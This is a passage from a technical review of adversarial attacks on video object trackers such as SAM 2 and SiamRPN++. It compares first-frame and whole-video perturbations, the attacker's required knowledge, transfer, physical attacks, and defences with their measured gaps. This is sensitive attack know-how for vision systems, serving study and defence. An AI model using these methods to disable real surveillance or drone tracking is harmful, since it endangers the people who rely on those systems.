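The first-frame result of 0.076 depends on information that a live attacker wouldn't have, because the attack alters one frame but uses 20 frames of the video to build its records. Q is 0.101 with ten frames and 0.131 with the first frame alone. It is fairer to compare VOSPGD's 0.172 with 0.131, because VOSPGD also needs only the first frame.

In the same comparison on the segmentation videos, DistractAttack lowers the average J&F to 22.0 and VOSPGD to 24.5. On SA-V, however, VOSPGD is stronger, with 24.7 against 27.1 for DistractAttack. Most of the damage therefore comes from attacking the first frame with a suitable objective, and the search for distractors improves modestly on an attack from 2023.

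The whole-video version depends much more on later frames. When Gebremedhin and colleagues limited its records to the first frame, it left Q at 0.742, hardly better than the image attacks. So the first-frame attack's advantage doesn't come from better information, since it had access to at most a fifth of each window.

### When the first mask is correct

With a box prompt, altering the first frame can spoil the first mask, and it also changes the image features stored with that mask. Tracking would probably fail after a wrong first mask even if the stored features were intact, so the Q scores can't show how vulnerable the memory itself is.

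The segmentation tests come closer to isolating the attack's effect on memory. In its standard configuration, SAM 2 returns a mask prompt unchanged as the first frame's output, so the perturbation can't corrupt that mask, though it can still alter the stored image features and the object pointer. Altering only the first frame lowers average J&F from 87.2 to 19.6, while altering all frames with the same budget of 4 lowers it to 62.0. A correct first-frame mask evidently doesn't help much if later frames can't match the features stored with it.

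| Frames altered | DAVIS 2017 | YouTube-VOS 2018 | MOSEv2 | SA-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 86.7 | 82.6 | 87.4 |
| All (ε = 8) | 59.4 | 44.5 | 49.4 | 50.6 |
| First only (ε = 4) | 15.9 | 9.4 | 31.0 | 22.0 |

The gap is smallest on MOSEv2, where an empty mask is sometimes correct. That would give the first-frame attack less of an advantage, but Gebremedhin and colleagues don't report how often SAM 2.1 returned empty masks on the segmentation videos.

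They also don't specify which frames L_mask and L_disp cover in the first-frame version. If SAM 2.1 returned the given mask unchanged, neither loss could have changed the first frame's output. L_mask alone still lowered J&F to 47.8, so it presumably acted through later predictions that use the altered memory. That would resemble VOSPGD's replay of the clean first frame.

### Was the whole-video attack as strong as it could be?

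The whole-video perturbation had to mislead SAM 2.1 in a hundred different frames, but it received the same ten optimisation passes as the single-frame perturbation. On the tracking videos, extending the optimisation to 15 passes lowered the whole-video attack's Q from 0.420 to 0.343, so that attack was still improving when the main experiment stopped. The first-frame attack's Q barely changed, from 0.076 to 0.071. On the segmentation videos, the whole-video attack was closer to its limit, and the extra passes lowered J&F by only about one point.

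AUV, the universal attack by Shen and colleagues, is a stronger reused perturbation. It lowered the J&F of a mid-sized SAM 2.1 to 12.1 on DAVIS17. DistractAttack's whole-video version left a J&F of 59.4 on DAVIS, although it computes a separate pattern for each video. Its first-frame version left 15.9, slightly above AUV's score. On YouTube-VOS, the first-frame version did more damage than AUV, leaving 9.4 compared with 19.2.

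These comparisons are rough, because the model sizes, videos and budgets differ. AUV's budget of 10 is unlikely to explain its lead over DistractAttack's whole-video version by itself, since reducing it to 8 on SAM 3 raised J&F only from 8.4 to 12.3. AUV's training is a more likely cause, because Shen and colleagues optimised the pattern over ten epochs on a large set of videos. In their test on SAM 3, altering all frames also did more damage than altering only the first, with a J&F of 8.4 compared with 23.3, which is the reverse of DistractAttack's ranking.

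None of these experiments tested an attack that creates a new perturbation for each frame of a SAM 2 video. The DistractAttack results therefore show that a good first-frame attack beats this particular reused perturbation, but leave open whether it beats per-frame attacks. Gebremedhin and colleagues report no running times, so it is unclear how much computation the advantage requires. Each pass of the first-frame version runs two copies of a large model through up to 20 frames.

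Zhou and colleagues had concluded the opposite, that attacking the first frame has only a limited effect on SAM 2. But they computed a DarkSAM perturbation on the first frame and then added it to all the later frames too, so their experiment doesn't test a first-frame attack in the sense used here. The perturbation did little harm even with a budget of 32. Gebremedhin and colleagues also found DarkSAM weak with box prompts, whether it altered one frame or all of them, so the choice of attack probably explains much of the disagreement.

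Zhou and colleagues also altered a single frame in the middle of a video, which did not significantly reduce accuracy. This fits how SAM 2 stores frames, since it keeps a lasting memory entry only for the prompted first frame.

### Why do Siamese trackers rank the attacks differently?

On SiamRPN++, with a budget of 16, the strongest reused perturbation reduced precision to 8.0%, while the optimised first-frame attack reduced it to 33.7%. DistractAttack's results on SAM 2.1 show the opposite order. Nobody seems to have tested why, so the explanations below are inferences from how the trackers work.

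A reused perturbation stays aligned with the target in a Siamese tracker but not in SAM 2. Nakka and Salzmann's pattern moves with the search region, whereas DistractAttack's whole-video perturbation is fixed to the frame, so the target moves across it. If a target 60 pixels wide crosses 600 pixels of the frame, ten different parts of the perturbation have to be effective against it.

Position errors also help the attacker less, because SAM 2 searches the whole frame and the errors don't build up. A whole-video attack therefore has to defeat it again whenever the target is visible.

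Altering every frame may restore part of the match between the target and the memory, as it probably did for the version of AUV trained only on later frames. For example, if only the first frame is altered, a clean target in frame 50 might match the stored target and the stored background equally badly, with scores of 0 and 0, so the softmax gives each a weight of 50%. If frame 50 carries the same perturbation, the scores might be 2 and 0, which gives the stored target 88% of the weight. An attacker who alters every frame can train the perturbation to counteract this effect, which doesn't arise when only the first frame is altered.

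Unlike a Siamese tracker, SAM 2 can also record in memory that the target was absent. A separate component predicts whether the target is visible, and when it is not, the model adds a learned "occluded" signal to that frame's memory entry (Ravi et al.). If an altered first frame makes SAM 2 predict that the target is absent in the next six frames, all six recent entries carry this signal, and only the altered frame's entry still shows a target. This could explain why the first-frame attack produces so many empty masks and why they persist through clean frames.

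DAM4SAM, a tracker built on SAM 2 with a distractor-aware memory, partly breaks this cycle. *Rethinking Memory Design in SAM-Based Visual Object Tracking* (2025) explains that DAM4SAM adds a frame to its recent memory only when it predicts that the target is present. Frames where it predicts the target is absent therefore can't fill that memory, but a wrong prediction of absence also keeps out a useful clean frame. DAM4SAM still keeps the memory entry from the altered first frame, and although it was the most resistant of the five SAM 2 variants that Gebremedhin and colleagues attacked through that frame, its tracking quality fell sharply.

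## What must an attacker know and control?

A first-frame attacker has to alter only one image, the one in which someone designates the target. In most published tests, the attacker also knows which object that person will choose, where the bounding box will be, and what the tracker's weights are. Outside a laboratory, the attacker may have to guess some of this.

### The image, the box and the weights

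The attacker must either supply the video or be able to alter it between the camera and the tracker. An attacker who supplies the video controls its pixels, but the operator may choose any frame and any object in it to track. The choice is easier to predict when an object detector makes it, because an attacker with a copy of the detector can compute the same box in advance.

| First-frame attack | When the attacker needs the weights | What else the attacker needs |
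|---|---|---|
| Optimised template, Chen and colleagues (2020) | For every video | The first frame and the target's box |
| Template generator, Yan and colleagues | Only to train the generator | The template crop |
| Universal template pattern, Li and colleagues | Only to train the pattern | The position of the template |
| VOSPGD, Jiang and colleagues | For every video | The first frame and the target's mask |
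| DistractAttack, *Distractors are the Real Enemy* | For every video | The prompt and, for the strongest version, 20 frames of the video |

In 2021, Chen and colleagues used the term "semi white-box" for generators that need the victim tracker only during training. The attacker still needs the tracker's weights for that training, so the term describes a faster attack, not one on an unknown model.

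Guo and colleagues argued that universal perturbations would often fail against trackers, because tracking depends on which object the operator designates. Li and colleagues' template pattern weakens this argument, since it works without knowledge of the target. But the attacker must still know where the box will be to place the pattern on the template.

If several people are in the picture, the attacker could prepare a perturbation for each. This might work on a Siamese tracker when the people stand well apart, because each template is a separate crop. When they stand side by side, the crops overlap, and the perturbations need to change some of the same pixels. SAM 2 stores features of the whole frame, so a perturbation made for one person would enter its memory whichever person the user marked. Its effect on tracking the other people seems to be untested.

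### What if the attack is one frame late?

If the attacker misses the first frame and alters the second, a Siamese tracker has a clean template. The altered frame affects one comparison, f(z, x₂ + δ), and both inputs are clean from frame 3 onward. In the earlier example of a 60-pixel target, the outermost positions on SiamRPN++'s map lie about 91 pixels from the centre in each direction, while the search region extends about 120 pixels. So even if the tracker jumped to the edge of the map, the next search region would normally still contain a stationary target's centre.

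In SAM 2, an altered second frame stays in the recent memory for only six frames, while the clean first frame remains in memory. In the closest test, Zhou and colleagues altered a single frame in the middle of a video and did little harm. Altering the second frame could do somewhat more harm, because SAM 2 has fewer clean frames in memory at that point.

Acting too early doesn't help either. An attacker who doesn't know when the operator will draw the box would have to alter every frame until then and compute each perturbation for a target the operator hasn't chosen yet.

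### What if the operator draws a different box?

Researchers normally start the tracker with the box the benchmark provides and compute the perturbation for that exact box. *Distractors are the Real Enemy* does this in its box-prompt tests.

Suppose the attacker expects a box of 60 by 60 pixels, for which a Siamese tracker cuts out a crop 120 pixels wide, but the operator draws a box of 70 by 70 around the same centre. The crop is then 140 pixels wide, and the tracker shrinks it to the usual 127. The perturbation fills only about 109 of those pixels, with a clean border of 9 pixels on each side. If the operator draws a box of the expected size but 5 pixels too far to the right, the perturbation shifts by about 5 pixels within the template, or two thirds of a feature cell. Both errors change how the pattern lines up with the network's filters, but nobody seems to have measured how much damage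 the attack would still do.

SAM 2 should be less sensitive to the box, because it encodes the whole frame before it uses the prompt. A different box may change the first mask, but it doesn't change the perturbed image features. The universal attack by Shen and colleagues is consistent with this, because a pattern trained with mask prompts also worked with point and box prompts. But they added the pattern to every frame, so their result doesn't show how well a first-frame attack would work.

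An attacker could prepare for an uncertain box by averaging the loss over many plausible ones:

minimise E_b [ L(crop_b(I + δ)) ] subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where I is the first frame, b a randomly drawn box, and crop_b the step that cuts out and resizes the template for that box. The resulting perturbation would probably be weaker on any particular box than one made for it alone.

### Resizing and compression

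Attacks on Siamese trackers usually perturb crops already resized to the tracker's input size. An attacker who controls only the video must perturb the original frame, which is harder when the target is small. If the target is 20 pixels wide, its crop is 40 pixels wide, and the tracker enlarges it to 127. The attacker can change only 4,800 colour values, about a tenth of the 48,387 in the enlarged template, and cannot reproduce the finest patterns.

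When the target is large, the tracker shrinks the crop, which averages out fine detail. The attacker can compensate by spreading each change over a block of neighbouring pixels.

The DistractAttack experiments apparently add the perturbation after resizing each frame to 1024 by 1024 pixels. An 854 by 480 frame has only 39% as many pixels, so an attacker who had to perturb it before resizing would have fewer pixels to change.

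Compression can remove a perturbation or enlarge it. JPEG converts each block of 8 by 8 pixels into frequency components and rounds every component to a multiple of a fixed step. Suppose the step is 20. If the attacker moves a component from 2 to 8, the change disappears because both values round to 0. If the attacker moves it from 8 to 14, the rounded value jumps from 0 to 20, so a change of 6 becomes a change of 20. The attacker can't rely on such jumps unless the optimisation includes compression.

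Chen and colleagues warned in 2021 that downsampling loses information, and they resized their visible patches during training to make them more robust. There seem to be no published tests of first-frame perturbations on recompressed or rescaled images. An attacker who can alter the image after the last recompression or rescaling avoids the problem.

### Can the attack work on a tracker the attacker has never seen?

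Without the victim's weights, an attacker can compute a perturbation on another tracker and hope that it transfers. Nakka and Salzmann tested this with two generators trained on SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50. The cooling-shrinking generator alters the template, while their own generator creates a false position with a reused perturbation. The table gives EAO on VOT2018 with a budget of 8. The first three rows come from their 2020 paper and the other four from their follow-up.

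| Tracker under attack | Clean | Template altered | Reused perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiamMask | 0.407 | 0.290 | 0.023 |
| SiamRPN++ (MobileNet) | 0.398 | 0.265 | 0.028 |
| SiamFC | 0.211 | 0.213 | 0.200 |
| SiamBAN | 0.340 | 0.190 | 0.024 |
| SiamCAR | 0.360 | 0.280 | 0.056 |
| DiMP | 0.323 | 0.362 | 0.235 |
| Ocean (online) | 0.374 | 0.189 | 0.081 |

The reused perturbation does much more damage than the template attack on every tracker except SiamFC, which neither attack affects much. On SiamMask, the template attack raises the number of restarts from 53 to 77, while the reused perturbation raises it to 1,298.

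The template attack is weak even on the tracker it was made for, so its small effect on other trackers doesn't necessarily mean that it transfers badly. It lowers EAO by 37% on the original SiamRPN++, by 33% on the MobileNet version and by 29% on SiamMask. Less of the effect transfers on OTB100, where the tracker is never restarted with a newly altered template. Precision there falls by about 10 points on the original tracker, by 5.4 points on SiamMask (from 84.0% to 78.6%) and by 1.9 points on the MobileNet version (from 85.5% to 83.6%).

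SiamBAN's large drop in EAO may be partly an error, because its clean accuracy, robustness, EAO and number of restarts are identical to those Nakka and Salzmann reported for SiamRPN++ in 2020. If someone copied the wrong row, the size of the drop is unknown.

These tests don't include the stronger template attack that Chen and colleagues optimise for each video. The drone-video results in *Attention-Enhanced One-Shot Attack against Single Object Tracking* cover five trackers, but they don't make up for this omission because the algorithm takes the victim tracker as an input.

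*Only Once Attack* claims the broadest transfer, but its abstract gives no scores for unseen trackers and doesn't state whether the maximum drop of 68.7% came from the transfer tests.

Even a strong attack can be weaker against a related tracker. The per-frame generator that Chen and colleagues built in 2021 removed 88.5% to 99.7% of the clean precision of the trackers it was trained on. Its perturbations removed only 22.6% to 60.0% when transferred between SiamRPN and two versions of SiamRPN++.

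An attacker can query the victim tracker instead of relying on transfer, but this isn't necessarily more effective. Nakka and Salzmann compared their universal perturbation with the IoU Attack by Jia and colleagues, which uses only the tracker's predicted boxes. On OTB100, the IoU Attack left SiamBAN with 68.2% precision and slowed it from 72.3 to 5.6 frames per second. The universal perturbation left it with 25.3% precision and barely affected its speed. Both attacks alter every frame after the first. To attack the first frame through queries, an attacker would have to run the tracker on many versions of that image before tracking began, which would normally require a copy of the tracker.

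### Transfer between versions of SAM 2

DistractAttack's first-frame perturbations transfer well between trackers built on SAM 2. *Distractors are the Real Enemy* tests SAM 2.1 and four variants (DAM4SAM, SAMURAI, SAMITE and SAM2Long). When a perturbation computed on one of the five is applied unchanged to another, tracking quality (Q) is between 0.076 and 0.192, compared with 0.836 for SAM 2.1 on clean video. When perturbations from the whole-video version of the attack are transferred in the same way, Q is between 0.447 and 0.642.

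This is a mild test of transfer, because all five trackers use the same SAM 2.1-Large weights. Their image encoders should therefore turn the same altered frame into the same features. The variants differ in how they use the network. SAMURAI, for example, considers motion when it selects memories, and SAM2Long follows several possible tracks at once. The low scores show that these different memory rules don't repair a bad first entry, but the scores are not evidence that the attack would work on a model with unfamiliar weights.

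The four sizes of SAM 2.1 (Tiny, Small, Base+ and Large) are a harder test because each has its own weights. The paper reports a Q of 0.387 to 0.420 across these sizes. The upper value matches the whole-video result on the Large model, so the range probably comes from the whole-video attack and isn't comparable with the first-frame scores above. It is also unclear whether these perturbations came from a model of another size or from the model under attack. The paper says that transfer across sizes "remains effective", but its text gives no first-frame score.

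A separate test measured whether perturbations still work on frames beyond those used to compute them. On ten videos, the researchers optimised perturbations over the first 100 frames and tested them on windows extending to frame 1,000. Q rose by 28.7% for DistractAttack and 46.1% for UAP-SAM2, which means that both attacks lost some strength. It is unclear from the description whether the researchers perturbed only the first frame or all of them.

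### Does a physical attack have to stay in view?

An attacker without access to the video could alter the scene in front of the camera. The main physical attacks on single-object trackers affect the frames in which the tracker searches for its target, so the adversarial object or light has to stay in view throughout the attack.

Wiyatno and Xu (2019), in *Physical Adversarial Textures That Fool Visual Object Tracking*, designed a poster that the tracker locks onto instead of the person walking in front of it. They attacked GOTURN, which cuts a new template from the previous frame at every step and so has no permanent first-frame template to corrupt. As the person passes, the poster appears in both the template and the search region.

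In *Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers*, Muller, Man and colleagues (2022) projected noise onto surfaces within the camera's view. Their attack, AttrackZone, typically needed 10 to 100 frames of continuous projection (about 0.3 to 3 seconds) to move the tracker's box where they wanted it. These times show how long the noise must be visible to cause a failure, but not whether the tracker recovers after the projector stops.

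In *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), a person opens a patterned umbrella after a drone has started following them, so the template is clean. The pattern makes the tracker predict a box that is too small, and the drone flies closer to restore the box's size. The pattern has to work again at each shorter distance to keep pulling the drone in. Xie and colleagues chose to draw the drone closer rather than make it lose the target, partly because an operator can reselect a lost target. Reselection would also end a first-frame attack, unless the attacker could alter the new template too.

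In 2021, Chen and colleagues showed how a physical object might have a lasting effect on a tracker by putting an adversarial patch on the target itself. SiamRPN switched to similar objects while the patch was visible, but they report that it may find the target again once the patch is gone, because its template is still clean. DiMP gradually adapted to the patch and came to focus on it more than on the target. This example shows that an object can contaminate a tracker's stored picture through updates, but they didn't measure how long the effect lasted.

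To act through the first-frame template alone, the object or light would have to be on the target when the operator draws the box and disappear immediately afterwards. If it stayed, it would appear in both the template and the later frames, which could make the target easier to match. A brief projection seems the most plausible method, but none of these physical studies tried it. In digital tests, Muller and colleagues' noise changed pixel values by about 14 levels, close to the limit of 16 in the 2020 first-frame attack. But a projection would also have to coincide with the designated frame and remain effective after the camera's processing, even though the attacker can't be sure exactly where the box will be drawn.

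## Which defences protect the template?

Researchers have tested few defences against first-frame attacks. A small cleaning network undoes most of the damage from two fairly weak template attacks on SiamRPN++, but two defences combined undo less than a tenth of the damage from a strong template attack on SAM 2.1.

### One image to clean

A tracker can spend longer cleaning its template than its search regions, because it cleans the template once, before tracking starts, but must clean each search region before the next frame arrives. However, if cleaning the template blurs a detail that distinguishes the target from a similar object, every later comparison lacks that detail.

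Defences that take longer don't necessarily clean images better. In *LRR*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2024) tried several methods on the search regions of SiamRPN++. The table lists those that need only one image, so a defender could also apply them to a template. It gives precision on OTB100 in percent.

| Cleaning method | Clean video | Cooling-shrinking attack | RTAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 47.2 | 32.7 |
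| Shrinking to 70% and enlarging again | 85.9 | 84.6 | 62.0 |
| JPEG compression at 90% quality | 90.1 | 58.7 | 66.1 |
| Diffusion, 1 step (146 ms per frame) | 87.9 | 83.5 | 52.3 |
| Diffusion, 50 steps (3,391 ms per frame) | 88.2 | 84.3 | 54.2 |
| DISCO | 86.0 | 83.6 | 86.3 |
| First stage of LRR, limited to one frame | 86.5 | 82.6 | 84.9 |

The diffusion method adds noise to the image and then removes it step by step, which is meant to remove the perturbation too. Fifty steps take over three seconds longer than one step and gain less than two points against either attack. Plain resizing works as well as diffusion against the cooling-shrinking attack and better against RTAA. Only DISCO and the first stage of LRR, which recompute each pixel's colour from the features of its neighbours, work well against both attacks. A diffusion model trained for tracking might gain more from the extra time.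 Xu, Gao and colleagues (2025) train one in *Towards Effective and Efficient Adversarial Defense with Diffusion Models*, using losses that also preserve the image's structure and meaning.

These results come from altered search regions, and the attacks apparently did not account for the cleaning step. An attacker who included resizing in the optimisation would probably lose much less of the attack's effect.

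A slow method also delays the start of tracking. In 3.4 seconds a camera delivers about 102 frames, and by then the target may have left the place where the operator marked it. The system could store those frames and process them later. A tracker that runs at 107 frames per second processes 77 more frames each second than the camera delivers, so it would catch up in about 1.3 seconds. This delay may be acceptable for surveillance but not for a drone that has to react at once.

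### A cleaning network for the template

*Enhancing Tracking Robustness with Auxiliary Adversarial Defense Networks* presents AADN, a network that transforms a crop before the tracker sees it. AADN has two separately trained parts, one for the template and one for search regions, and a defender can install either or both. The tracker itself stays unchanged. For the template, training looks for weights θ that solve

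min_θ max_δ L(f(D(z + δ; θ), x), y)

where D is the cleaning network, f the tracker, y the correct answer for search region x, and L the tracker's ordinary training loss for scores and boxes. The inner maximum stands for the worst perturbation δ within a small budget.

Finding that maximum exactly would take too long, so each training step approximates it. It adds random noise of up to 2.5 levels to the crop and runs the noisy crop through both networks. It then moves every pixel value another 2.5 levels in the direction that raises the loss, and adjusts θ to lower the loss on the perturbed crop. The training perturbations therefore change a pixel value by at most 5 levels, less than a third of the 16 that the optimised first-frame attack of 2020 allows.

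The tests on SiamRPN++ include two template attacks: the cooling loss of Yan and colleagues and the diminishing-feature attack. In the last column, the attacker knows about the defence and has retrained the attack on the tracker and AADN together. Success is given as a percentage.

| Template attack | Score | No attack | No defence | AADN | AADN, attack retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling loss | OTB100 success | 69.5 | 52.7 | 66.5 | 65.0 |
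| Cooling loss | LaSOT success | 49.6 | 39.3 | 48.9 | 47.1 |
| Cooling loss | VOT2018 EAO | 0.352 | 0.123 | 0.279 | 0.241 |
| Diminishing-feature | OTB100 success | 69.5 | 46.7 | 61.2 | 60.6 |
| Diminishing-feature | LaSOT success | 49.6 | 36.9 | 47.7 | 44.4 |
| Diminishing-feature | VOT2018 EAO | 0.352 | 0.139 | 0.288 | 0.268 |

AADN recovers between 64% and 93% of the score lost to template attacks when the attacker ignores the defence, and between 52% and 76% when the attacker retrains. Under the attacks by Yan and colleagues on OTB100, it recovers 82% of the success lost to the template attack and 61% of that lost to the search-region attack. After the attacker retrains, the figures are 73% and 32%. The template attack did less damage, which may have made it easier to undo. The AADN paper instead reports each gain as a percentage of the attacked score, which makes the defence seem to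 help the template less than the search region, with gains of 26% and 61%.

The "no defence" scores for the cooling loss may have been copied from Yan and colleagues' 2020 paper rather than measured again. They match the published scores on all three benchmarks, although the clean scores differ (an EAO of 0.352 in the AADN tests and 0.414 in the 2020 paper). The template attack did less damage in Nakka and Salzmann's re-run. If it was also weaker in the AADN tests, part of the apparent recovery is not due to the defence.

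Cleaning the template does little harm on unattacked video. Success on OTB100 falls from 69.5% to 67.2%, EAO on VOT2018 falls from 0.352 to 0.343, and success on LaSOT rises slightly, from 49.6% to 50.1%. The lasting errors that make template cleaning risky in principle are therefore small on average, though they could still matter in a few videos. Cleaning the search regions lowers the scores much more, to 64.0%, 0.245 and 43.2% respectively. The paper attributes this drop to a mismatch between processed and unprocessed images, but that can't be the whole explanation, because cleaning only the template creates the same mismatch.

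The defence also adds almost no delay. With the template part installed, SiamRPN++ runs at 104 frames per second instead of 107.

The main gap in these tests is that they omit the optimised attack of 2020, which the paper cites. The two attacks tested both produce the perturbation with a trained generator, and they do much less damage. An attacker with AADN's weights could run the 2020 optimisation through both AADN and the tracker, because gradients pass through both. The paper's transfer tests, on SiamRPN, SiamMask and Ocean, cover only attacks on the search region, so they don't show whether the template part of the defence works on other trackers.

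### Does language-guided resampling cover the template?

LRR, the full defence by Chen, Ren and colleagues, leaves the template unchanged. It rebuilds each search region in two stages. The first estimates every pixel's colour from nearby pixels in the current and earlier frames. The second uses a word for the target, such as "dog", to shift the points at which the first samples the image. LRR chooses this word with CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a common space, by picking the category name closest to the template.

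Under a first-frame attack, the tracker would still compute

f(z + δ, R(xₜ))

where R is the reconstruction. The later frames are already clean, so R has nothing to repair, and δ remains in every comparison. LRR's training doesn't prepare it for this case either. Chen, Ren and colleagues perturbed the image sequences but took the template from another, unaltered frame.

An altered template could also give LRR the wrong word, but this is probably the smaller problem, because a perturbation made for a tracker may not mislead CLIP and the word contributes little. Removing the word lowers precision on OTB100 from 89.4% to 86.0% under the cooling-shrinking attack and changes it by at most 1.5 points under the three other attacks. A wrong word could do more harm than a missing one, but *LRR* does not test this.

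The first stage might still be useful for templates. It reached 82.6% precision under the cooling-shrinking attack with one frame, compared with 85.9% with five, so most of its benefit doesn't depend on earlier frames, which a template lacks. A defender could run it on the first frame, but would need to test this separately.

### Training the tracker instead

Adversarial training trains the tracker on altered images so that it learns to handle them. The results in *LRR* suggest that the benefit can be narrow. Training SiamRPN++ on cooling-shrinking examples raised its precision under that attack from 47.2% to 80.9%. But its precision under SPARK fell from 69.8% to 65.1%, and its precision on clean video fell from 91.4% to 84.3%. These attacks, too, altered only the search region.

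*Improving adversarial robustness of visual trackers via feature regularized adversarial training* (Wu, Yu and Liu, 2026) presents a defence designed for trackers that take two images. Wu, Yu and Liu observed that the features of altered and clean images diverge at several depths of the network, and added a loss to keep them similar. This loss directly opposes the feature loss in the 2020 first-frame attack. The abstract claims the best results so far against attackers who know of the defence, but it doesn't report template attacks separately, so it doesn't show whether the method protects the first frame.

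### Defending SAM 2's first memory entry

*Distractors are the Real Enemy* tests two defences on SAM 2.1-Large and recomputes DistractAttack against each of them.

Robust-SAM makes the image encoder less sensitive. It factors each selected weight matrix as W = U P Vᵀ and trains only P, the diagonal matrix of singular values, which set how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns in its input. Gebremedhin and colleagues applied this to the convolutional weights in the encoder's last block, using altered frames from 5,000 videos. They trained a separate model for each version of the attack, at that version's budget.

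Memory reweighting needs no training. It ranks the stored entries by the model's confidence that the target was present, then multiplies each entry's keys, the features that SAM 2 compares with the new frame, by a factor that ranges from 0.75 for the lowest-ranked entry to 1.25 for the highest. Gebremedhin and colleagues took the idea from SAM2Long and widened the range of factors.

| Defence | Q, all frames altered | Q, first frame altered | Target missed by the mask, first frame altered (%) | No target reported, first frame altered (%) |
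|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.420 | 0.076 | 9.3 | 65.7 |
| Memory reweighting | 0.476 | 0.101 | 10.6 | 60.2 |
| Robust-SAM | 0.515 | 0.129 | 3.5 | 54.5 |
| Both | 0.532 | 0.133 | 4.5 | 55.5 |

Tracking quality without an attack is 0.836. Both defences together recover 27% of the quality lost to the whole-video attack but only 7.5% of that lost to the first-frame attack. The paper's main text gives only the whole-video figures and concludes that the defences offer partial protection. That conclusion overstates their protection against the first-frame attack, whose results are in the appendix.

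Robust-SAM accounts for nearly all of the small gain. With it, the mask overlaps the target in 42% of the frames where the target is visible, up from 25%. The average overlap in those frames is still only about 0.3, so the model finds the target more often but outlines it badly.

The defence's training examples may have been too easy, since they came from CPA, one of the image attacks that did little harm with box prompts. Training on a stronger first-frame attack, such as VOSPGD, could well give a better defence. It might also reduce accuracy on clean video more, but the paper doesn't report clean scores for the defended models.

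### Why confidence is a poor guide to a corrupt entry

Reweighting can help only if memory contains a better entry. After a first-frame attack, memory contains only the altered entry at first, and the error can pass to later entries through their masks. Because the factors are assigned by rank, some entry always receives 1.25, even if all the entries are bad.

The altered entry may also be ranked above the others. The confidence score estimates whether a target was present, not whether the stored features describe it correctly. The user marks the target in the first frame, so the score there should be high. If the model then classifies the target as absent in the next six frames, those entries rank low and the altered first-frame entry may rank highest.

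Even a correct ranking has a limited effect, because reweighting changes how much attention each entry receives but never removes an entry. Suppose a patch of a new frame matches an altered entry and a good one equally well, with scores of 2 each, so that each receives half of the attention. If the good entry ranks higher, the scores become 2.5 and 1.5, and the softmax still gives the altered entry 27%. If the altered entry ranks higher, it receives 73%.

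Under the whole-video attack, the model's confidence can vary from frame to frame with the quality of its predictions, so the ranking can help separate better predictions from worse ones. This may be why reweighting alone raises Q by 0.056 under this attack but by only 0.025 under the first-frame attack.

### Taking the template from another frame

Some simpler measures would change where the template comes from. There seem to be no published tests of any of them against a first-frame attack, so what follows is inferred from how the trackers work.

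The simplest defence is for the operator to draw the box on frame 1 and the system to crop the template from the same position in frame 2. If the attacker has altered only frame 1, the template is clean. A target that moves 4 pixels per frame would be 4 pixels off-centre in a 120-pixel crop, a small but permanent error. An attacker who learns of the rule can also alter frame 2. If the system instead picks the frame at random from the next second of video, the attacker has to alter about 30 frames, and the attack loses its main advantage of needing access to only one image.

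The system could also compare the features of the two crops and ask the operator to mark the target again if they differ greatly. Sudden motion or a change in lighting would cause false alarms, and someone would have to measure how often.

Combining several templates limits the effect of one altered frame. If one of three templates has an error Δ in its features, the average has an error of Δ/3. A median can reduce the error further. If a feature is 5.0 and 5.2 in two clean templates and 9.0 in the altered one, the average is 6.4 but the median is 5.2. However, the operator or a separate detector must supply the boxes for the later templates. If the tracker supplies them using the altered template, it may crop the wrong object, as can also happen with template updates.

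Asking the operator to confirm the target again limits how long the damage lasts. With a confirmation every ten seconds, an altered first frame could spoil at most about 300 frames before the next check. In a Siamese tracker, the new crop replaces the old template. In SAM 2, a new prompt adds a memory entry but leaves the altered one in place. The system would therefore also have to delete the altered entry and the recent entries and object pointers that the model derived from it.
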